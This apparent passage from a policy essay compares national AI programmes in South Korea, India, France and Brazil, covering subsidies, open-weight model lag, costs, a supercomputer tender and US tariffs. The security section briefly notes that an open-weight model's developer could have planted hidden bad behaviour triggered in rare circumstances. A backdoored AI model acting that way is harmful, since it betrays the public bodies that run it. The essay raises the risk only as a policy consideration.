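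Public money for the contest has been modest by industry standards. The ministry valued its support for the three remaining teams at about 120 billion won ($90 million), the cost of renting their Nvidia chips for six months (안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, roughly "120 billion won of GPU support for three teams"). In October 2026 the government announced a separate programme almost 40 times that size, in which it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. Of this, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 next-generation Nvidia chips and the rest is for training data. Participating companies must match the government's investment (Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The money depended on a budget vote in December, and the ministry planned to choose the lead developer by open tender (IT之家 (2026), *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型*,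 "South Korea plans a 4.7 trillion won programme for frontier AI").

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, defends running both programmes, saying that many industries need cheap, secure and specialised models rather than the most capable one. Critics think the new programme makes the old one redundant. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and ministries to prefer the stronger model once it exists, and Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest was already supposed to produce a frontier model (Lee, 2026, in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government says AI advanced faster than it expected. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the assembly, replied that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began, and that South Korea lacked a strategy.

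Bae has also asked whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still makes sense when the technology changes every three to six months. Any protected industry in a fast-moving field has this problem. A target of 95% of the best model's performance at least rises as the best model improves, but the jury, the timetable and the supply of chips did not adjust to the changes.

### India and France

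India subsidises computing power. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. By late 2025 the mission offered more than 38,000 AI chips to researchers and companies for about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and allocated it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months.

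Sarvam's first release after that, Sarvam-M in May 2025, was "national" only in a loose sense, since it was a model from the French company Mistral with further training in Indian languages. It attracted only a few hundred downloads in its first days, and critics asked why anyone needed it. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. OpenAI had been giving Indians a free year of one of its paid plans, and a subsidy can do little to help a national firm sell a chatbot when people can use a good one for free.

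France relies more on private investors and public orders. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, also took part. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets its branches use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral's chatbot reached a million downloads within two weeks of its mobile launch in February 2025, after President Emmanuel Macron urged people to choose it over ChatGPT.

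Neither country had a model that scored as high as Motif's, which was the best outside the United States and China in August 2026. But Mistral has paying customers in many countries, and nobody has to use it. Sales to buyers with a free choice were the test that mattered for South Korea's computer makers in the 1980s, and by that test Mistral has done better than its score suggests.

### How far behind the open models are

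The quality of open-weight models matters to any country deciding whether to train its own, because they are the free alternative. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

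The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October. Leading companies also have unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is longer.

Other estimates are mostly larger.

| Estimate | What it compares | Months behind |
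|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 3 |

Epoch AI's estimates come from its *Open-weight models* and its data on the gap. The most useful comparison is in *How far behind are open models?*, which separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones. Open models do much better on the public ones. Developers may have trained on similar questions, deliberately or not, so the three-month figure probably understates Kimi's lag on unfamiliar work. The gap also differs by task, and a country that wants a model for cyber defence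 should plan for about twice the general lag.

### What explains the small gap

Closing the Chinese market cannot be the main reason Chinese models are so close to the frontier. Brazil's computer makers did not catch up with foreign ones behind a closed market, and Motif reached tenth place even though nine out of ten users in its home market choose ChatGPT. Closure may matter more if developers learn to train models continuously on user feedback, because Chinese firms would then benefit from having hundreds of millions of users to themselves. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed-model laboratories to lead in this kind of training.

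Talent explains more of DeepSeek's success. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

Open publication lets those researchers build on each other's results. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, closely followed a design that DeepSeek had published. In infant-industry theory, this kind of learning between firms justifies public support, but the Chinese companies achieved it without a government scheme. Amazon had the same papers and weights, and better access to chips, yet ended up three months further behind. Publication alone therefore cannot explain China's lead in open models, which also required people who could use the published work.

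The most disputed explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three and supports export controls, so it had an interest in making the accusation, but its numbers were specific. Models trained mainly by distillation would trail the leading models by some months and do better on familiar tests than on new ones. Chinese models show both patterns, but so would models from a developer that had less computing power and tuned them to public benchmarks.

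If distillation contributes a good deal, the ban on American chatbots has done less to isolate Chinese developers than ordinary Chinese users.

### The cost of delay

A lag of three months sounds negligible beside the three to five years by which Brazil's microcomputers trailed the best price-performance abroad. But AI is getting cheaper much faster than computers did. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost falls by a factor g each year, a buyer who is L years behind pays

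M = g^L

times as much as a buyer at the frontier. With g at 13, a three-month lag gives 13^0.25, or about 1.9. A three-year lag gives 13^3, or about 2,200.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost multiple after three months | Cost multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 1.9 | 2,200 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 1,000 |
| 5-fold | 1.5 | 125 |
| 28% (American microcomputers in the 1980s) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

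The middle rows show the range from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which examined a different set of benchmarks. At Roodman and Bye's rate, a lag of less than five months is enough for a buyer to face the same 2.7-fold penalty as Brazil's three-year lag.

The calculation assumes that the buyer wants the same score from either supplier, can use only the lagging one, and pays today what the leader charged L years ago. It also assumes that prices fall at a steady rate, although Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At those rates, a three-month lag on the newest capabilities would nearly triple the price. A three-year lag would multiply it by roughly 1,000 to 1,600 if the rate of decline stayed constant after two years. If AI companies have been selling at a loss, some of the fall in prices came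 from investors covering those losses rather than from better technology.

Users would not pay the full increase because they have other options. In an invented example, the best foreign model can sort a customer's complaint for one cent and a clerk can do it for $2. A company with a million complaints a year would pay $10,000 for the foreign model and $19,000 for one that is three months behind. A model three years behind would cost $22 per complaint, so the company would use clerks and pay $2 million. Its costs would rise 200-fold rather than 2,200-fold. Many companies would leave the complaints unsorted because they would lose less that way than by paying clerks.

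The three-month figure may also be too high. Raschka's lag compares the best scores at any price, whereas the formula needs a lag in cost. Kimi's price per token was half that of Claude Opus 5.5, so its customers probably weren't paying 1.9 times as much, though a model that needs more tokens for the same task can cost more than its price per token suggests. On the other hand, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that closed models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance, so an open model that matches last year's closed models has to compete with what that quality costs from closed models this year.

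The formula omits some losses. If only the newest models can find a certain kind of software flaw, a ministry restricted to an older model cannot get that ability, however much it spends.

### Should a country train its own model?

Supporters of national models often begin by arguing that foreign developers have little reason to collect text in languages with few paying speakers, and that their models may handle local law and customs badly. The language argument is stronger for small languages than for Korean, since ChatGPT evidently serves Koreans well enough. A country can also train an existing model in its language, as Sarvam did with Mistral's, or publish good training data for every developer to use.

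Security is a better reason for some public bodies, because a ministry that sends documents to a foreign chatbot gives a foreign company access to them. South Korea's government said in July 2026 that it would develop a security-focused model for the public sector (Lee, 2026, in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Running an open-weight model on government computers would also keep the documents in the country, but the developer could have trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, and nobody can yet rule that out by inspecting the parameters. That risk may be tolerable for a tax office but not for an army.

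National models could also guarantee continued access to AI. OpenAI's withdrawal from China shows that a supplier can cut off a country. But a foreign company can't recall weights that users have already downloaded, so a country that keeps copies of the best open models would lose only later improvements. With costs falling 13-fold a year, that loss would become serious within a year. A national laboratory could keep improving the model if it still had chips, and both South Korean programmes use Nvidia chips. The share of the damage that these programmes would prevent, f in the insurance formula for chips, would be high if OpenAI left and low if the US government stopped chip exports.

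Bae justified South Korea's larger programme partly by the threat of cyberattacks with frontier models, but the ministry says it aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, which trail the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the programme succeeds, South Korea will have spent $3.5 billion of public money on a model similar to those it could have downloaded.

Adapting open models is therefore cheaper for most purposes, and Choi recommends that South Korea consider upgrading existing models instead of paying twice for data and computing. Interconnects predicts that open models will spread fastest in repetitive office work, where a company can tune a small model to one task. The savings are large once an open model can do the job, even though the best closed models keep becoming able to do harder jobs.

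The objection is that open models come from a handful of foreign companies, most of them Chinese, that publish for commercial reasons and could stop. Engineers who only adapt models may also never learn to train one. Brazil's minicomputer makers were in a similar position in 1984, when they needed new foreign licences. A country could guard against these risks by paying for a small team that trains models from scratch and publishes its methods, without requiring anyone to use the results. Motif's tenth place suggests that such a team need not be large, although it would still have to rent chips.

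## Brazil's AI programme since 2024

Brazil also pays for national AI, but it has not tried to close its market again. In July 2024 the government presented an AI plan for 2024 to 2028 with a budget of about R$23 billion ($4 billion). About R$13.8 billion was for innovation in companies, much of it as loans, and R$5.8 billion was for computing infrastructure and research. Brookings' *An unexpected opening for US-Brazil tech cooperation* counts more than 50 actions in the plan and notes that the government wants partnerships that transfer technology to Brazil. CAPRE also wanted technology transfer from computer makers in 1977, but it wanted them to have Brazilian shareholders as well.

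Foreign-owned companies can use all of the main measures in some form.

| Measure | What the government offers | What a foreign-owned company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer tender | A contract worth about R$959 million | Bid, with extra points for assembly in Brazil |
| Redata | Tax relief for new data centres | Claim the relief |
| Successor to Law 8.248 | Tax credit for research and local manufacturing | Claim the credit |
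| Serpro's AI partnership | State data centres and a share of revenue | Own part of the Brazilian partner |
| Federal cloud services | Public contracts, often through state companies | Supply the technology |

### Tax relief and public purchases

In September 2025 the government announced Redata, a package of federal tax relief for data centres that run on clean energy. According to Brookings, it was partly a response to new American tariffs. The government hoped it would attract foreign firms. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had already committed $1.8 billion to Brazilian data centres in 2024, and Microsoft $2.7 billion.

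The conditions were light. A company had to invest the equivalent of 2% of its equipment spending in projects that develop Brazil's digital industry, and offer 10% of its computing capacity to the domestic market, as Martins (2025) explains in *Brazil is Learning Achieving Tech Sovereignty is Easier Said Than Done*. A company that spent $1 billion on equipment for a data centre would have to invest $20 million. André Fernandes, who directs a technology law institute in Recife, told Martins that a research obligation was far too little for a policy on sovereign technology. He also objected that the capacity requirement was lower in the north and northeast, which have the least computing power. The government presumably lowered it to draw investment there.

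The 10% rule reserves computing capacity for Brazilian users but gives Brazilian manufacturers no protected customers. For example, a hospital in Recife might get computing time in a Microsoft data centre.

Public purchasing comes closer to the old policy. A 2021 procurement law lets agencies pay up to 10% more for goods made in Brazil, and up to 20% more if the goods resulted from Brazilian research. Engineers had asked for that distinction at their seminar in March 1976. Neither margin depends on who owns the factory. An article of the 1988 constitution favoured Brazilian-owned companies, but Congress repealed it in 1995, so a new ownership rule would lack the legal support the old one briefly had.

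### The supercomputer tender

On 20 August 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced that a national AI supercomputer would be housed at a science park in Macaíba, in the northeast. Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, puts the cost at just over R$1 billion. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) describes a wider package that includes more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development and has a large Chinese company as a partner. Eight days earlier, the government planned to buy two machines, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026).

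The tender's estimated value is R$959 million, or about $170 million. At Epoch AI's figure of $40,000 per Nvidia B300, the whole sum would buy about 4,200 chips, with nothing left for storage, networks or maintenance. India lent almost as many chips, of an older model, to one start-up, Sarvam.

One company must supply the entire system, support it for five years, train Brazilian staff and contribute to a Brazilian collection of AI software. The rules forbid consortia, which Queiroz thinks may exclude groups that need to combine their skills (*Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, 2026). The ban could hurt Brazilian firms most, because a small one might have joined a bid with a foreign manufacturer. It also fits awkwardly with the aim of a machine "free of any single supplier" (The Brazilian Report, *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded*, 2026).

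The government changed the scoring after it published the tender. Technical quality still counts for 70% of the score, but the weight of price fell from 30% to 10%, and national production now counts for 20%. Bidders prove national production by following the same "basic productive process" that the tax credit requires.

Suppose two machines earn the same technical score, only one supplier gets the 20 points for national production, and the price score is ten times the lowest bid divided by the bidder's own price. A local assembler that charged twice as much as its rival would lose five points on price and still win by 15. The budget rules out a price gap that large, so bidders will probably compete on how much computing power they offer for the money. Local assembly could then outweigh a moderate difference in performance.

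This is a strong procurement preference but not a market reserve. IBM would have earned the points for the System/32 because it planned to make the machine in Brazil. Queiroz (2026) notes in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* that foreign companies could still design and control the accelerators, although the government justifies the purchase as a way to reduce foreign dependence.

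Queiroz also found contradictions in the documents. The terms of reference require a guarantee of 10% of the contract's value, while the draft contract requires 5%, a difference of about R$48 million. On 29 October the foundation running the tender cancelled the bid-opening session and ordered another revision of the documents. Bidders will have 35 working days to submit bids once the new version appears, so the foundation will probably choose a supplier in 2027. The supplier may then take up to 520 days to deliver, so the machine would arrive in Macaíba in 2028 or 2029. In the meantime the supplier must provide at least 5% of the capacity remotely, and the documents do not clearly require that capacity to be in Brazil.

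### What the election changed

The government had already postponed the bids from 8 October to 4 November, which moved them past the presidential runoff. Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, had led the first round with about 47% to Lula's 45%. He had not said in his programme what he would do about the purchase, so suppliers had to consider whether the next government would still want the machine.

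Lula won Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flavio Bolsonaro asked for the result to be annulled after officials extended voting by two hours, according to PBS News's *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). Lula's new term begins on 5 January 2027.

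The election result kept the programme's sponsor in office, but the tender still stopped four days later because of problems with its documents. Lula also needs votes from a conservative Congress to pass budgets and tax relief. In his victory speech he promised to work with Congress and called for stronger digital regulation, one of the issues in dispute with the United States.

### The Serpro–MeetKai contract

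Serpro, the state computing company, designed its own system for tax returns in the 1970s, but in 2025 it invited private companies to develop and sell a "sovereign" national AI platform with it. It gave MeetKai Brasil 475 points and WideLabs 449, and signed a five-year contract with MeetKai on 27 July 2026. The partners expect revenue of R$31.4 million ($5.5 million) over the five years.

WideLabs complained to the federal audit court, the TCU. The court's auditors questioned 75 of the 85 points that MeetKai had received for technical capacity. Much of MeetKai's experience belonged to its American parent, MeetKai Inc., which had contributed it to the Brazilian company's capital. The auditors saw no proof that the parent had also transferred the staff and systems needed to do the work. The 75 points also included 20 for professionals who formalised their ties with the company after the call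 came out, and 10 for certification processes with no start date before the call.

MeetKai replied that Serpro's technical committee had examined and accepted the transfer, and that it would still be ahead without the ten certification points (Queiroz, 2026, *MeetKai contesta suspensão de IA soberana e destaca transferência de tecnologia*). The second claim is correct, but if MeetKai also lost the 20 points for late appointments, it would have 445 points, four fewer than WideLabs.

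The court's president, Vital do Rêgo, suspended the contract on 24 September, and the full court confirmed his decision on 30 September. On 2 December it unanimously lifted the suspension. Queiroz (2026) explains in *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana* that the court had read the confidential parts of the contract and concluded that letting the contract proceed until a final ruling would do no irreversible harm, but had not dismissed the auditors' doubts.

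The deal's terms support that conclusion. Serpro pays MeetKai nothing in advance and shares only the revenue it collects from customers. The partners cannot sell the platform until Serpro approves a business plan that lists every outside technology licence and tests the sovereignty controls. While there are no customers, Serpro can leave without penalty and offer the business to WideLabs. The court also warned that both partners were spending money at their own risk because it could still annul the deal.

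### What counts as national now

Vital do Rêgo named effective technological autonomy as one of the central issues still to decide. The court therefore has to consider a problem CAPRE faced with IBM, which is that a product can be national by one test and foreign by another.

| Product | Owner | Place | Design | Who can keep it running and change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/32, proposed in 1976 | American company | Brazil | American | IBM |
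| Edisa minicomputer, approved in 1977 | Brazilian company | Brazil | Japanese | Edisa, until it needed a new licence |
| Serpro–MeetKai platform | Serpro and a company with 50.0001% Brazilian ownership | Serpro's data centres or the government cloud | Partly from the American parent | Serpro, if it receives the promised rights and can use them |
| AI supercomputer | Brazilian public institution | Macaíba | Probably foreign accelerators | A Brazilian laboratory, with help from the supplier |

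MeetKai Inc. owns 49.9999% of MeetKai Brasil. The Brazilian company would have failed the 1984 law, which required Brazilians to own all of the voting capital. If voting rights are proportional to shares, its Brazilian partners would also fall short of the 51% that the 1991 law required. Their majority of 0.0002 percentage points is weak evidence of who directs the company or where its knowledge came from.

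Where data is stored is also a weak guide to who can obtain it. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities can in some circumstances demand data from a company under their jurisdiction even if its computers are in Brazil. Vital do Rêgo cited the law in his opinion. Ownership still matters because a foreign parent may have legal duties that a Brazilian company does not. Whether the law would apply to data in this partnership depends on what the parent can access, which the court has not settled.

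The more useful test is control, meaning whether Serpro could run and improve the platform if MeetKai left. MeetKai has promised an irrevocable, royalty-free licence and told the court that it had already transferred source code. Queiroz points out that the documents he examined do not include the deed or a full list of what it covers. Serpro would also need engineers who understand the code, and CAPRE made the same point about IBM's tape units in 1977.

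Choosing the rival would not remove the foreign dependence, because WideLabs built its Portuguese-language model, Amazônia IA, with Nvidia's technology and Oracle's cloud. The partnership is also tiny compared with what the state already buys abroad. Researchers at three Brazilian institutions, cited by Martins, found that Brazil had spent more than R$23 billion since 2014 on licences for software, cloud services and security from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Google. That is about R$2 billion a year, over 300 times the yearly revenue Serpro expects from the platform.

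### Foreign clouds in government

The state companies Serpro and Dataprev run a "government cloud" for sensitive federal data. Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* lists AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei among the suppliers of federal systems. Agencies can often hire the two state companies without an ordinary tender, and the companies then supply them with foreign technology. This preference brings Serpro customers, but it does not mean the technology is designed in Brazil.

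The audit court reviewed the government cloud in 2026 and found weaknesses in sovereignty, governance and continuity. AWS Outposts, a rack of Amazon equipment in the customer's building, relies on outside components for some of its management. The court ordered both companies to plan for at least two separate data centres for each supplier. Serpro says its partners have no direct access to protected data. This addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of a cut-off, because a supplier that cannot read the data may still be able to stop updates.

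Brazil has recently faced American pressure. In July 2025 the United States imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, and Brazilian banks with international business had to weigh American rules against Brazilian law. The United States lifted the sanctions that December. André Ramiro, a researcher whom Martins interviewed, says the government still uses American clouds because no other provider comes close to Amazon's and Microsoft's infrastructure.

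### CEITEC and the chip supply

Brazil depends even more on other countries for chips. The Rio Times' *Brazil Is 42nd in Digital Maturity* puts imports at $4.3 billion a year and estimates that domestic industry meets about 8% of demand, mostly with basic memory parts. The article gives no source for the 8%. If imports supply the other 92%, Brazilian output is worth about $370 million. Local companies package memory chips from imported silicon, so Brazil probably adds well under 8% of the value of the chips it uses.

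The state chip maker, CEITEC, has not changed this. It began in Porto Alegre in the early 2000s with used equipment donated by the American company Motorola. The federal government turned it into a state company in 2008 and opened its factory in 2010. CEITEC designed identification chips, including ear tags for cattle, but it never earned enough to operate without Treasury money. Its production line used a roughly 600-nanometre process, which leading manufacturers had used in the first half of the 1990s.

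In December 2020 the government of Jair Bolsonaro, Flávio's father, ordered CEITEC's liquidation because of the company's cost. The audit court halted the liquidation in September 2021, finding that the government had not properly justified it, and Lula's government cancelled it in November 2023. By then production had stopped and many engineers had left, so Brazil had paid both to build the company and to dismantle it. CEITEC is now preparing to make silicon carbide power chips, which control electric current in cars and solar equipment. These chips need much less precise printing than an AI accelerator, so an old factory has a better chance of making them, but Chinese and American manufacturers are far ahead in this market too.

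### The Section 301 case of 2025

The United States opened a new Section 301 investigation of Brazil on 15 July 2025. The same month, President Donald Trump raised tariffs on Brazilian goods to 50% under emergency powers. The emergency tariffs ended in February 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026) describes the result of the investigation as the first major measure of its kind against a single country since then.

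The investigation covered six areas: digital trade and payments, preferential tariffs for other countries, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. In its announcement, USTR (2025) put digital trade first. After two public hearings and more than 360 written comments, USTR (2026) imposed a 25% tariff on most Brazilian goods, which took effect on 22 July 2026. International Trade Insights (2026) lists the exemptions, which include aircraft, some medicines, pig iron and unflavoured instant coffee.

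The digital findings rest on two complaints. The first is that Brazilian courts secretly ordered American platforms such as X to remove political content and suspend accounts, and punished them for refusing. The second is that the central bank favours Pix, the instant-payment system it launched in 2020, over American payment companies. USTR also considered Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad but made no finding on them.

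The Brazilian government's reply, *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), denied that the court orders single out American companies. It said that Pix was open to foreign firms, that Google had been the largest company initiating Pix payments, and that the US Federal Reserve runs a similar system. These facts show that Pix is not a market reserve. The American complaint is stronger on conflicts of interest, because the central bank both runs Pix and regulates its competitors. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, the bank suspended WhatsApp's payment service, and it did not approve transfers through WhatsApp until March 2021.

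In the 1980s, Washington wanted Brazil to admit companies that it had shut out by law. The companies now in dispute already operate in Brazil and often lead their markets, and the disagreement is about the rules they must follow there. None of the six areas concerns the AI plan, the supercomputer or the preference for local assembly.

Brazil has reversed its legal argument. In 1985 it argued that services and investment were outside the GATT. WTO agreements now cover services and intellectual property as well as goods, so Brazil argues that the United States must take such complaints to the WTO instead of acting alone. This is a reasonable reading of the rules, but it gives Brazil little practical protection. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing it.

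Exporters are again bearing the cost. Embraer lost orders in 1987 to the mere threat of tariffs, but this time the tariffs are real. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed another 10% on finished aircraft and more on sugar to "help bring Brazil to the table", as the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, put it in Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) reports that Brazil called the proposal an attempt to change its rules on Pix and digital commerce, said it would not yield and kept open the option of retaliating. USTR has set a hearing for 14 January 2027.

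### The old reserve in the present debate

Supporters of a national technology policy tend to remember the reserve as a lost chance. Silva, Zuffo and Lejbman (2026), in *Soberania digital no Brasil*, describe two opportunities that Brazil took and then abandoned: the minicomputer in the 1970s and free software from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. They want investment in computing and chips to become a "state policy", one that survives a change of government. CEITEC's near-closure is good evidence for their view. But the 1991 tax relief has lasted under seven presidents and mostly paid for assembly, so a policy can last without producing much Brazilian design.

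Other defenders draw different lessons. Marzinotto Junior blames American pressure, which would suggest preparing for sanctions before starting a similar policy. Ivan da Costa Marques blames the security services for ending open discussion, which would suggest that Serpro and Dataprev should publish more of their contracts.

Economists critical of Brazil's electronics policies, such as Batista, treat the market reserve period as a warning. On their reasoning, the points for local assembly in the supercomputer tender repeat an old mistake, because researchers may get a weaker machine so that a factory can do some of the work in Brazil. The market-oriented critics whom The Rio Times summarises argue that self-sufficiency in chips is neither realistic nor necessary, since even the European Union could not achieve it with a €43 billion programme. Their argument does not rely on the reserve. On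 the other side, a new institute in Curitiba estimates that Brazil needs about R$800 billion of investment to join the world's top five in digital sovereignty by 2035, nearly 35 times the budget of the AI plan.

Silva and colleagues make a more modest proposal, based on RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone can use without paying for a licence. They also point to a small chip factory at the University of São Paulo, where Zuffo and Lejbman teach, that costs about a tenth as much as a conventional one and can make chips at 100 nanometres. With RISC-V, Russia's Baikal designers would not have needed Arm's licence, but they would still have depended on TSMC's factory. Brazil would also depend on a foreign factory to make an AI accelerator. A Brazilian design and factory could be enough for simpler chips, such as those in sensors and meters.
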